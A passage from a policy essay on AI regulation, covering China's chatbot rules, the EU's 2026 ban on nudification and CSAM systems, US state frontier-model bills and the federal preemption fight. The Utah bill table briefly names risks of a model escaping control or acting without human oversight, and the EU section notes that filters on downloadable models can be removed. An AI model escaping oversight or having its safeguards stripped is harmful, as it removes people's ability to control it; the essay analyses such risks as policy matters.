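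The fines are small, normally at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or double that if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The power to suspend a service matters more. On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the companion features in their general assistants, Doubao and Qianwen. ByteDance let Doubao users move their data to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, so it stayed in the companion business. Companies running other chatbots reported an influx of users and began to require identity checks.

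### Regulation without legislative bargaining

China's national legislature passes statutes, but government ministries can issue binding measures themselves, as GlobaLex's *Finding Chinese Law on the Internet* explains. China has no general AI statute, so the chatbot rules are based on laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information, and on regulations protecting minors online. Jia and Long (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, describe the same legal basis for the draft rules.

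The rules did not need a legislative majority or face a possible governor's veto, and they went from draft to taking effect in less than seven months. In California, the main duties in Adam's Law will take effect nearly two and a half years after Bauer-Kahan's first chatbot bill.

Regulators still made concessions after taking comments by email and post for a month. The draft, as Singer and Sheehan describe it, required each user's consent before a company trained a model on that user's conversations. They thought this would be a major blow to Chinese developers and expected the CAC to soften it. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. The CAC also dropped a requirement for a human to take over a conversation about self-harm, and a ban on imitating elderly users' relatives.

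The draft let a child use an emotional companion with a guardian's permission, but the final rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors even if a parent agrees. The final rules also give companies more freedom to use data than the draft did. This combination looks like a compromise a legislature might reach, although there is no public record of who asked for it.

The origins of these rules also complicate the explanation that victims came first, under which laws would follow local victims. Singer and Sheehan found no equally publicised case in China, but noted that Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit against Character.AI. An American family's case therefore probably helped produce a Chinese rule. Foreign victims can evidently put a problem on the agenda, at least where regulators follow other countries' debates closely.

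### The AI Act of 2024

The EU's AI Act follows European product-safety law, in which a company must show that a risky product meets certain requirements before selling it. The Act bans a few practices. It puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, and lighter duties on many others.

Deepfakes received lighter treatment under Article 50, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form and organisations that publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições* (2026) reports that a later review by the European Commission, the EU's executive, found a potential gap because the Act's bans did not cover systems that make NCII or CSAM.

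In May 2024, a month before the AI Act was signed, the EU adopted a directive on violence against women that requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, a year before it proposed the directive. The Act also took effect first, since member states have until June 2027 to comply with the directive.

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, as such models became widely used. Since August 2025, providers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties became binding more than a year before the EU's ban on nudification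 tools took effect.

### What the 2026 ban covers

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act. Its main purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, because the technical standards companies needed were late. The ban on nudification and CSAM systems was added during the 2026 negotiations, after the scandal over Grok.

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two prohibitions. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter CSAM, regardless of consent. This prohibition has an exception for legitimate work under national law, such as police investigations and safety testing.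 In Britain, testers need ministers to make separate regulations for such an exception.

A company may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. For a general-purpose image editor or chatbot, the ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- its design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- a user can produce it without significant technical modification;
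- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A company that offers a photo editor with no filters is breaking the ban if ordinary users can repeatedly use it to digitally undress strangers, even if its advertising shows only holiday pictures. If the company had trained the model to refuse such requests, filtered the output and fixed the loopholes people reported, it would probably comply, even if a few fakes still got through. The recitals, which explain the purpose of an EU law, accept safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of abuse.

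This test avoids the difficulty that led to the veto of California's chatbot bill AB 1064. In the EU, a foreseeable failure alone does not make a product illegal, because the provider can cite its safeguards. The test is weakest for models that anyone can download. A user may be able to remove a safety filter by deleting a line of code, and it is unclear whether that is a "significant technical modification". The recitals say only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source.

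The ban also covers use, but only by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore does not break this ban, though he may break national criminal law. Most American states instead passed laws that punish the boy but not the toolmaker.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for the AI Act's other banned practices. The prohibitions have applied only since 2 December 2026, so there is no enforcement yet.

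### Was the ban traded for the delay?

The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for systems used in areas such as employment, policing and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponed rules cover software that decides school admissions, marks students' work and watches for cheating. The omnibus therefore delayed children's protection from unfair grading, although it sped up their protection from fake nudes. This is consistent with Best's account of campaigns that focus on harms with a villain.

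Parliament's defenders of the AI Act may have accepted the delay in return for the ban. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban "one of our key demands" when the deal was announced, according to Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU*. The other negotiator, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, emphasized the "pause button" and mentioned the ban last.

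But the Council, which represents the member states, also wanted the ban. *EU countries to discuss banning sexual deepfakes, AI-generated CSAM* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 17 February that governments were already considering it, with growing support but some doubts about its scope and timing. The Council adopted its negotiating position, with its own version of the ban, on 13 March, five days before Parliament's committees voted on theirs. The ban is often described as Parliament's addition, which leaves out the Council's role.

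The best evidence is the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 17 April, which lists five unresolved topics. The ban is one of them, but both sides had already agreed that it should cover sexual deepfakes and CSAM and be narrowly worded. The high-risk delay is not on the list.

| Issue | Council's position | Parliament's position | Final law |
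|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudification and CSAM systems | In favour | In favour | Included |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws | Keep them under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Leave them mainly to the product laws | Only machinery moves to its own law |
| Deadline for older systems to mark AI content | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for national testing schemes, known as sandboxes | 2 December 2027 | Earlier | 2 August 2027 |
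| Supervision of systems built on a company's own model | The EU's AI Office alone | National authorities can step in | AI Office alone, but it must answer national requests within four months |

In the last four rows, each side gave something up. The sides had no such conflict over the ban, so the Council had little reason to demand a concession in return for it. The talks overran in late April because of the product rules, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

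The ban may still have made the package easier to support. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Some members who disliked the delay may have abstained or voted in favour because of the ban. But even if everyone who abstained had voted against the package, it would have passed by 192 votes. Without the ban, nearly a hundred supporters would also have had to change sides to defeat it. That seems unlikely, though the vote totals don't show why members voted as they did.

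The delay probably helped the ban pass more than the ban helped the delay. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August, so both institutions had to finish quickly, and the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. A separate bill on nudification tools would have had no such deadline and might have taken years. The ban may also have slightly eased the delay's passage. The negotiating record contains nothing like the open American attempts to pair children's safety with federal preemption, though party groups may have made private promises before March that don't appear in these papers.

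### What changed for general-purpose models

The omnibus barely changed the duties of providers of general-purpose models. It kept the definition of systemic risk, the requirements for testing and incident reports, and the dates they apply. Under one small amendment, the Commission can no longer use a separate act to give general legal force to the codes of practice that help providers show compliance. It still assesses whether a code is adequate, and providers can still rely on one that passes.

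The larger change is in who supervises the products built on these models. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, now has sole authority over most systems in which the same company makes the model and the product. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms. It can demand access to a system, inspect company premises and impose fines. A company such as OpenAI or Google therefore answers to the same office for its model's systemic risks and for its chatbot's safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

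The ban also adds a practical duty for those companies, because the expected safeguards include cleaning training data and teaching a model to refuse requests. Developers have to do much of that work on the model itself, even though the ban formally applies to the finished system. An EU law on sexual images therefore affects how companies build general-purpose models, without replacing or weakening the existing rules on catastrophic risk.

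## State bills on frontier models: California, Utah and Illinois

On 29 September 2024 Governor Newsom signed two California bills on AI-made CSAM and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Exactly a year later he signed a milder frontier-model law. In 2026 legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois introduced bills covering both child safety and catastrophic risk. None of these became law, but Illinois passed a separate bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk.

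### California's two decisions

The two CSAM bills, AB 1831 and SB 1381, extended existing crimes to images made or altered with AI. Prosecutors had previously needed to prove that an image showed a real child. The district attorney of Ventura County, who backed AB 1831, said his office had been unable to prosecute eight cases because of this requirement. Kaylin Hayman, a teenage actor, campaigned for the bill after a man used AI to put her face on sexual images.

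SB 1047, by the Democratic senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

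| | AB 1831 and SB 1381 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's decision | Signed | Vetoed |
| Votes | Overwhelming support from both parties | About three to one in each house |
| Main supporters | Prosecutors and child-safety groups | AI-safety groups, the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk |
| Main opponents | Little organised opposition | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture investors, some Democratic members of Congress |
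| Who would bear the cost | People who make, share or keep the images | Developers of the most expensive models |
| Stated reason for the decision or bill | Prosecutors could not act without proof of a real child | Newsom: the bill regulated models by size and cost, not by how people use them |

Newsom argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". This is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but it supports broadening the bill at least as well as vetoing it. He also worried about holding back an industry that is very important to California, a concern that the CSAM bills did not raise.

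Newsom's two decisions in 2024 suggest that child safety had an advantage over frontier safety, but two from autumn 2025 suggest the opposite. He signed the frontier-model law SB 53 and vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept many chatbots away from minors. In both years he vetoed the bill that could have kept a company's product off the market. How much a bill restricted developers therefore predicts his decisions better than whether it was about children.

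SB 53, also by Wiener, kept the 10^26 threshold and the whistleblower protections. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the outside audits. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 tied its largest penalties to the cost of training the model.

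New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Sources disagree on whether the final act requires an audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators removed an audit requirement under heavy industry influence. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. The NYU account fits better with *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, which calls Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers.

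### What Utah's HB 286 would have required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill, set out in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), applied most of its duties to "large frontier developers". These were companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had used at least 10^26 operations to train a model. They would have had to publish one or two plans:

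| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish it | Every large frontier developer | Large frontier developers that run a chatbot with at least a million monthly users and likely to attract minors |
| Harm it addresses | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Death, injury or severe emotional distress of a minor |
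| How the harm happens | The model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control | The chatbot behaves in a way that would count as intentional or reckless in a human |
| What it must describe | Danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, protection against theft, risks from the company's own use of its models | Risk assessments, safeguards, outside assessments |
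| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days |

A company would have written its own plans, but the bill would have prohibited it from violating them or making misleading statements about them. The bill did not let the state reject a weak plan. The company would also have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model. The maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general could sue for it.

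The bill would also have protected employees who reported a serious danger to the public or to a minor. A large developer would have had to offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on its investigation. An employee punished for reporting could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay. A court could have ordered an employee who brought a baseless claim to pay the company's legal fees.

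Comparing a chatbot to a human avoids the question of whether software can intend anything, but companies must still guess when a conversation recklessly causes "severe emotional distress". The combination of thresholds was a bigger weakness, because it would almost certainly have excluded Character Technologies, the defendant in the Garcia case. The child protection plan was therefore much better suited to the Raine case against OpenAI than to a smaller company selling companion chatbots.

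### From committee to the White House memo

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. Axios reported that White House officials then held several conversations with Fiefia over about two weeks, urging him to drop the bill. A source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

In *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, a one-sentence memo of 12 February 2026, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal reason and did not mention children, although Trump's executive order of December 2025 had made an exception for state child-safety laws.

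A few days later, Fiefia defended the bill on the House floor by telling the story of a teenager named Adam, apparently Adam Raine, who he said had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. Fiefia said the company had rushed out its product to beat a competitor and that "they didn't follow their own safety protocols." Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports that the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which put it on hold. The bill never received a final vote.

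Fiefia's speech makes the best case for putting both subjects in one bill. If a company releases a model before finishing its own safety checks, it could endanger a suicidal teenager and also make the model easier to misuse for an attack. Requiring companies to publish safety procedures and follow them addresses both risks.

The legislature's leaders objected mainly to the frontier half of HB 286. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids", according to the Deseret News. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader and sponsor of most of Utah's earlier AI laws, said the state had so far regulated particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The leaders backed another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm and require them to refer suicidal users to crisis services. It passed the House and a Senate committee.

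Nine bereaved or affected parents asked the governor and legislative leaders to reconsider HB 286. A January poll had found that more than 90 percent of Utah voters favoured every part of it. But in another survey, 80 percent of respondents thought parents were primarily responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, and only 3 percent named the state government. Support for a proposal in a poll does not show that voters would punish a legislator for dropping it.

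### Nebraska and Tennessee

Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* identified similar bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois. The Tennessee and Illinois bills had the same title, and the Illinois and Utah bills had nearly identical definitions. The Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued for the bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois. The four bills' combination of existential threat and child safety therefore probably came at least partly from a shared template.

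In Nebraska, the Republican senator Tanya Storer introduced LB 1083, which required plans from large frontier developers and large chatbot providers. Storer's *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (2026) says the bill aimed to make companies publish how they protect against "severe risks to children and the public". At the hearing on 9 February, Storer cited teenagers who had killed themselves with a chatbot's encouragement. She said the bill complied with Trump's order because the order allowed state rules on minors. That argument covers only half the bill, because the plans it required for preventing biological attacks are not rules about minors.

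Nobody testified against LB 1083, and the state attorney general's office supported it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. Storer made it her priority bill. It reached the floor on 24 March, but on 17 April the legislature postponed it indefinitely, so it could not pass that session. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) gives these dates but no reason for the postponement. On 14 April the governor had signed a separate chatbot law as part of a larger bill. That law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and adds safeguards for minors, according to Ungovr (2026), a guide to state AI laws.

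The sponsors in Tennessee gave children even more prominence. Representative Jason Zachary said that families "shouldn't have to wonder" whether the AI their children use has basic safety measures. Senator Ken Yager cited families' worries about "what AI is doing to their kids". Their press release, reproduced in the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* (2026), described the Garcia and Raine cases before mentioning attacks from North Korea and China and the risk of biological weapons.

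Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed Tennessee's AI safety bill and that the sponsors had included its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). Amendments narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk and limited the chatbot rules to large services.

The Senate may have gone further. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), Yager offered an amendment in April that reduced the bill to child safety, and said the White House had suggested narrowing it. The committee approved that version 6 to 3. The article is an automated summary of the meeting, so its details may be unreliable, and StateScoop's later account still describes duties for frontier developers.

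Cutting the frontier half would not have satisfied the industry. The trade group NetChoice argued that both halves violated the White House's policy framework for AI, because the frontier half regulated how companies develop models and the other half burdened lawful conversations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed the House bill. In its letter, *TN HB 1898*, Mann (2026) shared the sponsors' concern for young people but called the bill poorly tailored to protecting them.

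The Senate sent its version back to committee on 15 April. The House passed its own version 94 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate never passed it. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support than it looks, because House members could vote for the bill knowing it had already stalled in the Senate.

### Illinois chose the narrower bill

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced both kinds of bill in Illinois. Her combined bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was the broadest of the four whose full texts are easy to compare. Its child-safety duties applied to any provider of a large chatbot with at least $25 million in annual revenue, so it could reach companies that had never trained a frontier model. Unlike Utah's bill, it also banned developers from using or releasing a model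 that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

SB 3261 had a drafting flaw. It defined a child-safety risk as one from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot run by that same developer, so a smaller chatbot company could have argued that it had no such risks to assess. The bill also set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for frontier developers but $50,000 for chatbot providers, and it required annual audits only of the developers.

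Edly-Allen's other bill, SB 3312, covered only catastrophic risk. She presented both bills at a hearing in April, along with a third restricting certain AI features for minors (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). Other senators had their own chatbot bills, so legislators could drop child safety from a frontier bill and still address it in other legislation.

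The text that became law went into SB 315, a bill that had begun in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. (Legislatures often reuse such a bill to save procedural steps.) Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 11 May. It replaced the whole text and took its title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from SB 3312. The main differences are:

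| | SB 3261, the joined bill | SB 315, draft of 11 May | SB 315 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety plans and incident reports | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audits | From 2027 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury |

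The child-safety duties were already absent from the first draft of SB 315 on AI, so they were not lost in the final bargaining. The enacted definitions contain no category for minors or chatbots, and the duties to publish plans, undergo audits and report incidents all concern catastrophic risk.

The audits caused more argument. Senate Republican leader John Curran said in committee that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Senators then added rules on competence and conflicts of interest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor with a financial interest in the company or making payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

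An auditor will check whether the developer followed its safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could pass its audit and still release a risky model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The penalties match those proposed in Utah.

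OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while groups representing startups and the wider technology industry criticised the audits. The Senate passed it by 52 to 5 (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*), and the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

Neither sponsor relied on child safety in the remarks Dougherty quoted from the signing. Edly-Allen said Illinois would not wait for Congress. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI. He also cited Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because of its hacking ability. By 2026 a sponsor could point to reported incidents to illustrate frontier risks, which was much harder when Wiener was arguing for SB 1047.

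The larger companies had another reason to prefer the narrow bill. OpenAI told senators that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a de facto national standard, and state lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Neither California's law nor New York's covered child safety, so adding it in Illinois would have made the three laws less uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the final act closely follows the other two. Edly-Allen is not on record as giving this reason for her choice, but it explains the result better than a lack of concern for children would.

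### Did joining the subjects win votes?

None of the four bills that combined frontier-model rules with child-safety plans passed, and none of the three enacted frontier-model laws contains such plans. This alone is weak evidence about the effect of combining them, because the three laws passed in states that Democrats control (California, New York and Illinois), while three of the four combined bills were in Republican states, where pressure from a Republican White House mattered more.

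Illinois is the closest comparison because the same senator sponsored both versions in the same session. The narrow bill passed almost without opposition, so it did not need child-safety provisions to attract votes. Because the joined bill never reached a floor vote, there is no way to tell how many votes its child-safety provisions would have gained or lost.

In the Republican states, combining child safety with rules on frontier models probably helped the bills early on. It gave conservative sponsors a reason for regulating large technology companies that their voters already accepted, and an argument that the bills complied with Trump's order. The unanimous committee vote in Utah and the lack of opposing testimony in Nebraska are consistent with that. But those states had no similar bill on frontier models alone to compare, and requiring transparency from a few very large companies might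 have been popular anyway.

In Utah, combining child-safety measures with frontier rules did not shield the frontier rules from White House opposition, and Schultz's objection to those rules also stopped the child protection plans. Nebraska's separate chatbot law suggests a similar drawback to combining the two. Tennessee's experience, however, suggests that frontier rules were not the only obstacle. A state commission's report, TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), lists two other chatbot bills that legislators turned into requests for studies. The only chatbot bill to pass there was a narrow ban on chatbots presenting themselves as qualified mental-health professionals.

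## Child safety in the fight over federal preemption

The White House memo against Utah's bill was part of a longer campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Since May 2025 the campaign's supporters have tried a budget bill, an executive order and several proposals to Congress. Most of these attempts made some exception for child-safety laws or offered new federal ones in exchange, while state laws on frontier models got no such exception.

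### The moratorium of 2025

At a hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested pausing state AI laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. The House put a ten-year ban into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate then changed the ban so that only states that backed off AI regulation would get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure, as Brown and O'Brien reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

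Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who co-wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, opposed the ban. She wanted to protect both state CSAM laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a performer's voice. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. According to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*, states that wanted a share of $500 million in AI funding would have to accept a five-year pause on AI regulation, with exemptions for laws on children's online safety, CSAM, deceptive practices and publicity rights. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*.

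### Why the exemption satisfied so few people

The compromise listed child online safety and CSAM laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could keep. But it appeared to protect them only if they addressed AI without placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary published the same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition probably applied to the whole list, because a comma separated it from the last item. They thought the ELVIS Act would fail the test, since nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

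The condition would have done the least damage to the oldest kind of deepfake law. Virginia's 2019 amendment never mentions AI and applies equally to a Photoshop edit, so a company would have struggled to argue that it burdened AI disproportionately. Chatbot laws were much more exposed because they regulate only AI. In *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids*, Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, named pending chatbot bills in New York, Minnesota and North Carolina among those at risk.

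Cantwell's statement also listed criminal laws on NCII, a doubtful example because the same statement implies that election-deepfake laws with criminal penalties would have survived. Its point about lawsuits was stronger. States, school districts and parents were suing social media companies over algorithms that allegedly hooked children, and the companies could have argued that those claims unduly burdened "automated decision systems", which the moratorium also covered.

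Even a law that met the condition might have spent years in court. Arnold and Bullock expected that any company facing enforcement could sue the state, and that the vague standard would lead to a lot of litigation. A coalition of more than 130 organisations made a similar argument in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, pointing out that many recent child-safety laws burden AI systems by design because states had passed them to address problems those systems created. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the text without consulting it.

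Supporters could answer that naming child safety in the text showed what Congress intended, and that a court would hesitate to interpret the exemption in a way that left it with no effect. Arnold and Bullock accepted that other readings were possible. Deleting the condition would have settled the question, but it would also have let a state keep a broad AI law by describing it as child protection. The combined bills of 2026 suggest that advocates of a uniform national policy had reason to worry about this.

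### The vote of 99 to 1

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday evening. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she said the language could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal legislation, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, so she objected to the timing more than to preemption itself.

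Blackburn and Cantwell then proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 shortly after four in the morning on 1 July 2025. Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The moratorium was less unpopular among senators than that margin suggests. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it, and Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, agreed that just hours earlier it had looked likely to survive. Once the deal collapsed, supporters had little reason to publicly support it.

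Child safety was only one reason for opposing the moratorium. Most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had signed a letter against it to defend the power of states to regulate AI in general. But senators of either party found the appeals from bereaved parents hard to dismiss. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death, wrote that a moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

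The moratorium would also have covered laws on frontier models, and nobody had proposed exempting those laws. Its defeat left California free to pass SB 53 that September.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump returned to the subject on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Section 8 told officials to write a proposal for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the administration's policy. The law firm guide Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* quotes the subjects the order left to the states:

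1. child safety protections;
2. computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms;
3. the state's own purchase and use of AI;
4. other topics that officials might add later.

The list does not include frontier-model laws. Its fourth item would have allowed officials to add them, but the administration's later proposal did the opposite.

The order's exception for child safety limits only what officials may recommend to Congress. It does not formally apply to the sections that direct the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and put some of their broadband money at risk. The exception also doesn't define child safety, so sponsors in Utah and Nebraska had to guess whether a bill that was half about children would qualify.

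### The framework of March 2026

The White House released its proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on 20 March 2026. The four-page document made recommendations to Congress and created no legal duties (Holland & Knight, 2026). The first of its seven subjects was protecting children and empowering parents (DLA Piper, 2026).

The framework asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the request specifically included state regulation of AI development. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act closely fit that description.

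Sources differ on how the framework would treat state laws that protect children. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* says states could go on enforcing laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* says states would keep power over "generally applicable laws", the siting of infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. If children's laws survive only when they are generally applicable, the framework repeats the problem of 2025, because a state's CSAM law would be safe but a law written for chatbots might not be.

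Two days before the framework appeared, Senator Blackburn published a draft federal law called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She had ended the moratorium, and the draft was her attempt at the national law that she had said should come first. Alston & Bird found that it broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and that it would repeal Section 230.

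### The bargain of June 2026

By June the White House was negotiating an explicit trade with Blackburn and other senators. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, relayed an Axios report of the terms. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass three federal measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, an age-verification requirement, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a right to control AI replicas of their voice and likeness. Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

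These terms come close to what Blackburn had asked for a year earlier. She gave the Kids Online Safety Act as her example in 2025, and the NO FAKES Act would give performers nationwide roughly the protection that the ELVIS Act gives them in Tennessee. The terms appealed to the White House because a measure that had lost 99 to 1 on its own might pass as part of a bill that bereaved parents supported.

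Under the reported terms, states would give up their AI laws in exchange for federal rules on children and likenesses, but would get no federal rules on catastrophic risk. New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027, so a three-year block passed in 2026 would have suspended it for nearly all of its first three years.

Free-speech groups objected to the online-safety half of the exchange. The AI-safety groups also objected, but they mostly wanted to keep the state laws.

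### The House passes the KIDS Act

Meanwhile, the House was working on a children's package that did not depend on the exchange. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act combined twelve bills, including a version of the Kids Online Safety Act, an update of the COPPA privacy law, rules on AI chatbots, and age verification for pornography sites. A House committee approved it 28 to 24 in March 2026, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*.

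Preemption was one of the Democrats' main complaints about the KIDS Act. IAPP's *US Energy and Commerce Committee advances KIDS Act to full House vote* reported that Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would not let states pass stronger laws to protect children. In June he and the Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, agreed on a new version that would let states do so. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that Pallone called the result "a floor, not the ceiling". The negotiators also removed a sentence saying that the bill did not require companies to weaken encryption, and its removal is likely to revive the dispute that held up EARN IT.

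The House passed the new version on 29 June by 267 to 117. As with the Take It Down Act, it used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but this time the bill had only eleven votes to spare.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the Act would displace a state law only where the two conflict, meaning that a company could not obey both or that the state law would obstruct Congress's aims. The Act expressly preserves state laws that give minors greater protection, as well as state product-liability law, which several of the lawsuits against chatbot companies rely on. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules alongside the FTC.

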